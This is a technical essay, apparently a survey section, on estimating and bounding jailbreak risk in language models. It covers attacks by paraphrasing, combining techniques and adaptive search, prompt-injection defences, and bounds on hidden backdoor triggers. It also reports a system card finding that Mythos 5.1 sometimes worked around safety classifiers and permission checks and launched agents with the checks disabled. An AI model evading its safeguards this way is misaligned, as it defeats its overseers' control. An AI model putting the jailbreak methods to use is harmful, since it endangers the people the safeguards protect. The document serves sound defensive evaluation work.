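A back-test draws both of its samples from the same source, but real attackers may write queries that the source almost never produces. An estimate can then be correct for the tested distribution and far too low for the deployment. The average risk is a weighted sum over queries:

μ = Σ P(x) p(x)

Here P(x) is the share of queries that are x, and p(x) is the risk of x. When attackers change which queries they send, P(x) changes, but every p(x) stays the same as long as the model does. In the earlier example, 1% of queries had a risk of 0.01 and the rest had almost none, so the average risk was 0.0001. If attackers sent only queries from that 1%, the average risk would be 0.01, a hundred times higher.

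### Rewording a request

Attackers can depart from the tested distribution just by choosing different words. Angell and colleagues used xAI's Grok-3 to paraphrase StrongREJECT requests, then used the paraphrases to forecast the risk of new queries. They asked for 25 versions of each request, but not for wording that would get past a refusal. The table shows their risk estimates for two of the requests, one about demeaning people because of their gender and one about spreading hostility to foreigners.

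| Request | Model | Risk of original wording | Risk of riskiest paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning people | Phi-4 | 0.000000000005 | 0.0015 |
| Demeaning people | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000014 | 0.0014 |
| Demeaning people | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Hostility to foreigners | Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Hostility to foreigners | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Hostility to foreigners | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

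In the first row, a test of the original wording would give a risk of 5 in a trillion. A test that picked one of the 25 paraphrases at random would give at least 0.0015/25, or 6 in 100,000, which is 12 million times higher. Both results could be correct, because they describe different distributions.

Direct sampling could not confirm the smallest figures, since at 5 in a trillion a tester would need about 200 billion outputs to expect one success. The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high. The paraphrases generally kept the meaning, but a few softened it. In one request about disputing a credit card charge, the paraphrase left out the user's admission that they wanted to trick the shop.

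However, direct sampling supports the main finding. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 ordinary outputs each from the original wording and the riskiest paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% on Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5-7B. An outside attacker would not know which paraphrase was riskiest, but could try all 25.

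### What carries over to a new distribution

Let P be the tested distribution and D the deployment distribution. Suppose no query is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, so that D(x) ≤ k P(x) for every x. Then

deployment risk = Σ D(x) p(x) ≤ k Σ P(x) p(x) = k × tested risk

For example, 10,000 attempts without a success give a 95% upper bound of 0.0003. If k is 10, the 95% bound for the deployment is 0.003. The limit on k has to hold only for queries that can produce harmful outputs, since the others add nothing to either sum.

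After n attempts without a success, the deployment bound is about 3k/n. The bound becomes useless when k reaches a third of n, because it then equals 1. For 10,000 attempts, this happens when k is about 3,300. An attacker can easily exceed that by always using one rare kind of query.

Nobody can measure k for every possible text. A tester could instead group queries by language, topic and attack template, and compare each group's share of the test with its share of real traffic. But this assumes that the mix of queries within each group is the same in both, and attackers have an incentive to pick the most effective wording within a group.

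A single query can make k enormous, even if it is too rare to matter much. The chi-squared divergence is less sensitive to this because it averages over queries:

χ² = Σ (D(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

The difference between the deployment risk and the tested risk μ is the sum of (D(x) − P(x))(p(x) − μ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of χ² times the variance of p(x) in the test. Risks lie between 0 and 1, so that variance is at most μ(1 − μ), which gives

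deployment risk ≤ μ + √(χ² × μ(1 − μ))

The table applies both bounds to a tested risk of 0.0001, treating that figure as exact.

| Change in deployment | k | χ² | Bound from k | Bound from χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use only one kind of query, 10% of the test | 10 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| One kind goes from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Attackers use only one kind, 1 in a million of the test | 1 million | 1 million | None | None |
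| A kind that the test could not produce appears | Infinite | Infinite | None | None |

The chi-squared bound is usually the weaker one for rare events because it depends on the square root of the tested risk. Making the tested risk 100 times smaller lowers the bound only about tenfold. The chi-squared bound is the tighter one in the second row, where one kind of query becomes much more common but remains a small part of the traffic.

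If the test could not produce a certain kind of query, P(x) is zero for those queries and neither bound applies. If they make up 1% of queries in deployment, they could add as much as 0.01 to the average risk. For an attacker who sends only such queries, the risk could be as high as 1, and observing more failed attacks from the tested distribution would not lower that limit.

Wu and Hilton discuss testing on a distribution wide enough to give a nonzero probability to every input that could occur in deployment. This makes k finite but enormous. If k were a billion, showing that the deployment risk was below 0.001 would require showing that the tested risk was below one in a trillion, which is one reason to want estimators for such tiny probabilities. Failure would also have to be defined very narrowly, or the model would sometimes meet the definition by accident on strange inputs.

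### Three kinds of attacker

Some attackers generate each attempt independently with a fixed method, such as adding random typing errors. ASR@N describes these attackers well, and a tester who used the same method can apply a forecast such as SABER's to them.

Other attackers learn from each refusal, which breaks the independence behind those forecasts. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success. If that chance never changed, ten attempts would succeed at least once 9.6% of the time. If each refusal raised it by one percentage point, they would do so 43% of the time. Learning can also lead an attacker toward approaches that don't work, so the forecast could instead be too high. A tester can still use the binomial formulas by treating each whole search, with a fixed budget and a fresh start, as one trial.

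When attackers depart from the tested distribution, the result depends on how they search. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that keeps rewriting the request had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than DeepInception's. When they cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and gave DeepInception five answers instead of one, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower than DeepInception's.

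An attacker who already has a reliable method will use it, so the average over other methods is irrelevant. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks against each of ten models. Against GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the average was 9.13% and half of the attacks never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* found that other settings of an attack succeeded on requests where its best setting failed, so an attacker with several methods can do better than the best of them alone.

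### When a method becomes public

Suppose one attack query in a million uses a certain trick, and the trick works half the time. It adds 0.0000005 to the average attack risk, too little for most tests to detect. Then someone posts it on a popular forum, and soon a tenth of attack queries use it. It now adds 0.05, which is 100,000 times more, although the model has not changed. The successes also come close together, because thousands of people switched to the trick in the same week. Past traffic does not contain this change, so Deployment Simulation would miss it too.

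Developers respond by blocking the trick, but often only in its published form. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online communities for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the safety research group FAR.AI. They rewrote most of them before testing because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. They think the underlying mechanism carries over.

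### Fixed and adaptive attacks compared

Timm and colleagues combined 67 such techniques into two sets of attacks, with 1,000 random combinations in one and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer in the other. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas covering weapons of mass casualty and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
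|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Expertise raised the share of universal jailbreaks 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini, although the expert did not tailor the combinations to either model. For the two models that showed no universal jailbreaks, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of random combinations that would be universal. Timm and colleagues use the same rule to estimate that finding one by random search would cost more than $14,200 on average. A lucky attacker could pay far less, and someone who already knows a working method would pay nothing for the search.

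They left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Franco (2026) ran such attacks on 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. On Claude Opus 4.8, fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts, while an adaptive search succeeded on 8.52% of requests. On Claude Fable 5, the figures were 0.04% and 5.02%.

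These percentages exaggerate the gap, because each template attempt was a single query, while each search could try several prompts. Franco applied six templates to every request. Together they broke at most 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5, assuming every success came on a different request. The search therefore broke at least eight times as many requests on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many on Fable 5. About half of its successes on Fable 5 came at the first step, so tailoring a prompt to the request may matter as much as learning from refusals.

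The 5.02% success rate does not contradict the zeros for Fable 5 in the table. Franco counted successes on single requests across a much wider range of harms, and the search succeeded on only 0.6% of the cybersecurity requests.

In studies of defences, adaptive attacks also succeed more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examines attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. On one small model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The choice of cases may explain part of that difference, since the adaptive attacks ran on 40 vulnerable cases and the fixed ones on 420. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against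 most of them, although the rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

### Estimation or adversarial search

An optimised search by a skilled red team is better evidence of the risk from determined attackers than an estimated average risk. A single method that works repeatedly proves a weakness without any assumption about the distribution of attacks. The average risk can be 0.0001 even if one attack succeeds 94% of the time, as long as the tested distribution rarely includes that attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence cannot count as robust if any adaptive attack breaks it.

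A failed search proves much less than a successful one, because it gives no upper bound on what a better search would find. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can miss a failure by searching the wrong kind of input or by getting stuck. It can also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and a probability estimate would show how rare they are.

Estimates are also useful for comparing versions of a model, because many of the errors affect both versions alike if the requests, attack and judge stay the same. The result still depends on the attack. Franco found almost equal rates for Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5.1 under adaptive search (8.52% and 8.75%), but rates of 3.00% and 7.63% under one-shot persuasion. The order reversed on cybersecurity requests, with 9.24% for Opus 4.8 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1 across both attacks. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable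 5.1, which may account for some of these differences.

Estimates from simple attacks can also show where a model is weakest. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, the areas where random combinations did best on Grok and Gemini were mostly those where expert combinations did best, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But both sets used the same 67 techniques, and the correlation covers only ten model-area pairs. An adaptive attacker might find weaknesses that neither set exposed.

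The best use may be bounding ordinary misuse. Many people who ask for something harmful will rephrase the request a few times and give up. A test that includes varied wordings could approximate the distribution of their requests, so a modest k would be plausible.

Estimates can also help red teams find jailbreaks. If a change to a prompt raises its risk from one in a billion to one in a million, a red team that samples 100 answers will see only refusals before and after the change. An accurate estimate would show that the change helped, and Angell and colleagues suggest using such estimates to guide jailbreak searches. Jones and colleagues propose continuing to measure query risk after release and refitting the forecast as new queries arrive. That would let the forecast follow gradual changes in what attackers send, but a newly published method could cause harm before the next update.

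## What can be guaranteed and how to state the result

A developer preparing a release may have a binomial bound from one test, an importance sampling estimate from another and a forecast from a third. These figures can differ by a factor of 100 without any of them being wrong, because they have different guarantees. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, a study of failure rates in ordinary software, Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out that rare-event methods typically give a single estimate or an approximate interval, so comparing them fairly with a method that gives a guaranteed interval requires first choosing the kind of result.

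| Kind of result | Methods | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact upper bound | Direct sampling with a binomial bound; *BEAVER* | The binomial bound is too low in at most 5% of tests, and *BEAVER*'s never is | Independent draws for the binomial bound; exact token probabilities for *BEAVER* |
| Unbiased estimate | Importance sampling, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, Weighted Ensemble | Right on average over many runs | Exact weights, and a proposal that can produce every harmful output |
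| Large-sample interval | Standard-error intervals around those estimates | Contains the true value about 95% of the time once the sample is large enough | The sample is large enough, which the data cannot confirm |
| Conditional forecast | SABER, the straight line through ten scores, QLD, GA-AMLS | None if the assumed shape is wrong | A Beta distribution, a Gumbel tail, independent activations or a fitted prior |

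All of these also assume that the judge is right.

An unbiased estimate can still have an unreliable interval. Liu and colleagues prove that their Weighted Ensemble estimate is unbiased with any number of walkers, but its errors approach a normal distribution only as that number grows. With too few walkers, most runs may return zero and an occasional run may return a value that is far too high, so a standard-error interval is of little use.

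### Why a cleverer search cannot lower the bound much

Suppose a tester wants a 95% upper bound of e that holds for every possible model. We can divide the possible query-answer pairs in one attempt into 1/e cells, each with probability e. For a bound of one in a million, there are a million cells.

Suppose a safe model has no harmful cell, and an unsafe model is identical except for one harmful cell, chosen at random. The unsafe model's true risk is then exactly e.

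Each evaluation shows whether one cell is harmful. Until the tester finds the harmful cell, the only thing to learn from past evaluations is which cells to skip. The harmful cell is equally likely to be any of them, so n evaluations find it with a probability of at most ne. If they miss it, the results look exactly like those from the safe model. A method that gives the safe model a bound below e will then give the unsafe model the same bound, which is wrong. This happens with a probability of at least 1 − ne. For a 95% bound, that probability can be at most 0.05, so

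n ≥ 0.95/e

A bound of one in a million therefore takes at least 950,000 evaluations. Direct sampling takes about 3 million, because random draws often land in cells the tester has already checked. Unless the tester assumes something about where the harm lies, even a perfect search can reduce the number of evaluations only by a factor of about three.

The argument holds only if the probability is spread over many answers. If a model gave one particular refusal half the time, evaluating that refusal once would settle half of the total probability. Evaluating individual answers helps when answers are very short, but not when they are long. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 in 10^20.

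Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a similar result for hidden triggers, inputs that make a model misbehave when it otherwise acts exactly like a safe model. If triggers make up a share e of inputs, m queries find one with probability at most m × e in the worst case, even when the tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The paper also covers triggers that are more common in deployment than in the test. Suppose a trigger always causes harm and appears in one test query in a million but in a tenth of deployment queries. After 10,000 test queries, even the best estimator has an expected error of at least 0.025 on either the safe model or the triggered one.

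Srivastava proposes getting around this with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activations to detect whether a trigger is active. But the number of samples needed for the paper's guarantee grows with the square of the required precision. With a probe that is right 95% of the time, both when a trigger is active and when it isn't, estimating the risk to within one in a million at 95% confidence would take about 120 trillion samples. The method may be useful for common triggers, but the guarantee requires too many samples to help with rare ones.

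### What an unbiased estimate proves

Importance sampling can estimate a risk of 0.0001 from 500 draws if the less safe version of the model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the deployed model. If it misses some kinds, the estimate can still support a lower bound on the risk, but not an upper bound.

Let X be an unbiased estimate that is never negative, and let p be the true risk, so X has mean p. If X were at least 20p in more than 5% of runs, those runs alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20p, which is p. That is impossible, so

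P(X ≥ 20p) ≤ 1/20

By Markov's inequality, X/20 is a 95% lower confidence bound on the risk, where X is the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 0.000002, we can be 95% confident that the true risk is above one in 10 million. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for SCARCE has the same 20-fold margin.

Repeating the run improves the bound. Each independent run has at most a 1/1.82 chance of giving an estimate of 1.82p or more, so the chance that all five of five runs do so is at most 5%. The tester can therefore divide the lowest of five estimates by 1.82 instead of a single estimate by 20.

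No similar calculation gives an upper bound. A method that returns 1,000p in one run out of 1,000 and zero in the rest is unbiased, but 99.9% of its runs return zero whether p is one in a billion or one in 10,000. The earlier proposal that almost never produced harmful code behaved much like this.

The lower bound that Nazeri and colleagues calculate from known harmful answers is also one-sided. In one experiment, they asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, they proved that the risk was at least 0.00004%. The same budget allowed only about 70 directly sampled answers. None was harmful, which gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The true risk could be anywhere between the two, a range of more than 100,000-fold. Lowering the upper bound would require more sampling, because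 finding more harmful answers raises only the lower bound.

### Mixing in the deployed model

A tester can get an upper bound from importance sampling by taking some of the draws from the deployed model. Before each answer, the software picks the deployed model with probability s and the less safe version otherwise, and the chosen model writes the whole answer. If P(y) is the deployed model's probability of writing y and U(y) is the less safe version's, the proposal is

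Q(y) = s × P(y) + (1 − s) × U(y)

Since Q(y) is at least s × P(y), no weight P(y)/Q(y) can exceed 1/s. The chance that a draw is harmful is also at least s times the true risk. If k draws contain no harmful answer, the binomial bound on that chance is about 3/k, so the bound on the true risk is

3/(sk)

With s = 0.1 and 10,000 draws, this bound is 0.003, ten times the 0.0003 from direct sampling. In effect, only the 1,000 or so draws from the deployed model count towards the proof. Finding some harmful answers does not remove this limit, because the deployed model may write other kinds of harmful answer that the less safe version never does. An even split only doubles the upper bound compared with direct sampling and leaves half the draws for finding harmful answers, so it may be a good compromise when the tester needs both a bound and an estimate.

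Mixing the models at every token gives far less protection, because the largest possible weight for an answer of T tokens is s^(−T). This means k draws without a harmful answer prove only that the risk is below about 3/(s^T × k). With s = 0.5 and T = 20, the bound drops below 1 only after about 3 million draws, and at 200 tokens it is useless. Angell and colleagues also let the deployed model take over after the opening tokens, so that T counts only the tokens before the switch.

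### Assumptions that could lower the bound

The evidence suggests that similar jailbreak queries can have very different risks, so a harmless result for one query cannot be assumed to hold for its neighbours, and one evaluation cannot be assumed to cover many cells. In experiments by Angell and colleagues, ordinary rewording changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. Zhou and Wang found that one opening token could raise the chance of harmful output from near zero to above one half.

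Proofs about how a program works can help much more. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor that reads a single number. A logic solver proves that the monitor always works on inputs below 50. Inputs of 50 or more make up only 0.57% of use, so the tester can sample only from those. If all k sampled inputs pass, the 95% upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.0057 × 3/k. A bound of one in a billion then takes about 17 million tests instead of 3 billion. In experiments on programs whose rare failures were concentrated in a few regions, their tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. But it works on deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and fairly simple arithmetic, which are very different from language models.

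For language models, the closest equivalent is *BEAVER*. It extends the most likely partial answers first and tracks the total probability of acceptable answers, violations and unresolved answers. The probability of violations plus that of unresolved answers is an upper bound on the risk that does not depend on sampling.

*BEAVER* tested five open models on 300 adversarial prompts designed to produce toxic text, with answers of at most 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the model with the lowest upper bound, the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a toxic answer were 9% and 32%. On 142 of the 300 prompts, the method proved that the probability was at most 10%. It took about two minutes per prompt. The bounds hold with certainty, but an upper bound of 10% is far too high to rule out rare failures. To save memory, the method also skips the least likely tokens at each step, which can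 leave up to 1% of the probability unresolved at every partial answer it extends.

The method can stop extending a partial answer once the text is toxic, because nothing written later can undo that. It has to keep extending a polite refusal, because the model might still go on to write something harmful. Nobody has proved for a large model that harmful continuations of common refusals have a tiny total probability, but such a proof would let the method skip most of the tree of possible answers.

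*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) extends such bounds from single prompts to a whole distribution. It describes the distribution in a purpose-built programming language, draws prompts from it independently and applies *BEAVER* to each. It reports with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This lower bound is much better evidence of danger than of safety, as are most certificates for language models so far.

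Another approach is to estimate probabilities from a network's weights without running it. ARC, which also published Wu and Hilton's study, describes its goal in *Competing with sampling* as outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a first success on small networks with random weights. The method treats the values inside the network as roughly following bell curves and calculates the most important corrections layer by layer. Using about as much compute as N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The method gives estimates rather than guaranteed bounds, and it relies on the weights being random. Training creates patterns that it does not track, and ARC is still working on how to include them.

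### A complete example

Suppose a developer expects 10 million attack queries after release. The testers draw 20,000 queries independently from their attack distribution, sample one answer to each from the finished product, and find no successes. They then draw 5,000 new queries from the same distribution, sample answers from a less safe version, and use importance sampling to estimate a success probability of 0.000002. The harmful draws have an effective sample size of 12, which gives a relative error of about 29%.

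| Figure | Success probability | Expected incidents in 10 million queries | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact 95% upper bound | 0.00015 | 1,500 | Independent draws and an accurate judge |
| Importance sampling estimate | 0.000002 | 20 | The less safe version covers the main kinds of harmful answer |
| Large-sample 95% interval | 0.0000009 to 0.0000031 | 9 to 31 | The same, with enough draws |
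| 95% lower bound from Markov's inequality | 0.0000001 | 1 | An unbiased estimate and an accurate judge |

The direct test is compatible with the estimate but hardly supports it. If the true probability were 0.000002, 96% of such tests would have no successes, and if it were ten times higher, 67% still would. The developer should therefore report both 20, the best guess, and 1,500, which is what the test can guarantee. The exact upper and lower bounds are both right at least 90% of the time, not 95%.

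The number of incidents also varies by chance. If 20 are expected, the actual number would fall between 12 and 29 about 95% of the time. If the judge detects only 90% of harmful answers, the upper bound rises to 0.00017, or about 1,700 incidents.

A direct test would need 30 million attempts without a success to show that the expected number of incidents is below one. That is three times the size of the deployment, and the ratio is the same for a deployment of any size.

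The developer could state the result like this:

> We tested the release version of the model on 1 December 2026, with its production system prompt, filters and decoding settings. We drew 20,000 queries independently from our attack generator and sampled one answer to each. Our judge and human reviewers found no harmful answers. With 95% confidence, fewer than 15 in 100,000 attacks from this generator succeed. At that rate, 10 million attacks would cause about 1,500 incidents. Our best estimate is much lower, at 2 in a million, or about 20 incidents. It comes from 5,000 answers by a less safe version of the model, with an effective sample size of 12. It will be too low if the released model gives harmful answers of a kind that the less safe version rarely writes. We looked for such answers but cannot rule them out. We do not claim that any particular request is safe, or that incidents will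 stay below 1,500 if attackers use other methods or learn from refusals. The result no longer applies if we change the model, its settings or its safeguards.

The full report would include the settings, the judge's instructions and measured error rates, the number of runs, and any estimates of zero. It would also include the results of testing the method on planted failures or back-testing it.

### System cards, safety cases and release decisions

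Developers publish safety results in system cards, which accompany new models. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that Anthropic has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, but it gives no upper bound on the probability of a jailbreak. Because Fable 5.1 is better at cybersecurity tasks than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the model's cybersecurity classifiers, so they also block some harmless requests.

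That summary does give a frequency for a different problem. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, or launched other agents with the checks disabled. This figure counts only the cases that monitoring caught, so the true share could be higher.

Anthropic reported on attacks by internal and external red teams against the cybersecurity safeguards of the earlier Fable 5. When those safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 are expected rates in ordinary traffic and do not bound the success rate of attacks. The 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes safeguard testing, so it sets no standard for such a bound.

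Some evaluators use confidence bounds. Chaudhary and colleagues cite Amazon as having adopted statistical certification. Timm and colleagues applied the rule of three to universal jailbreaks, but their result concerns how hard it is to find one by chance, not how many attack queries will succeed once someone has found one.

A finding of "no evidence of a jailbreak" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much testing was done. For a human red team, the number of attempts matters less than the testers' skill, the hours they spent and the access they had, because their attempts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution.

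A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To include a tail estimate in one, the developer first has to decide how many incidents would be acceptable. Suppose the limit in the example is 100 incidents in 10 million attack queries, or a probability of 0.00001. The estimate of 0.000002 is five times below the limit, but the upper bound of 0.00015 is 15 times above it, so direct testing would not show that the limit is met.

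More testing could settle the question. A new test of 300,000 attempts would meet the limit if it had no successes, but the chance of that result is only 55% even if the estimate of 0.000002 is exactly right. Planning for 630,000 attempts and allowing up to two successes raises the chance of meeting the limit to 87%. The developer could also add safeguards and repeat the test. A developer that relies on the estimate instead has to explain in the safety case why the less safe version is unlikely to have missed a major kind of harmful answer. If a single incident would be unacceptable, a direct test would usually be too large to run, and most of the argument would have to rest on other evidence, such as safeguards that block the whole topic.

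Choosing between versions of a system can also weaken a bound. If a developer tests 20 versions and releases the one with the best result, that result is more likely to be due to luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* corrects for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. With 20 versions, the zero-success bound rises from 3/n to about 6/n, so 20,000 attempts per version would support a bound of 0.0003 instead of 0.00015.

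Any such guarantee also stops holding when certain conditions change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of a safety judge, but the bound holds only while the model's weights, decoding, system prompt and distribution of prompts stay the same. Developers often change system prompts after release, and attackers can change their prompts at any time. A safety case that relies on a tail bound therefore needs to list the changes that would trigger a new test and describe how the developer would detect a change in the mix of attacks.
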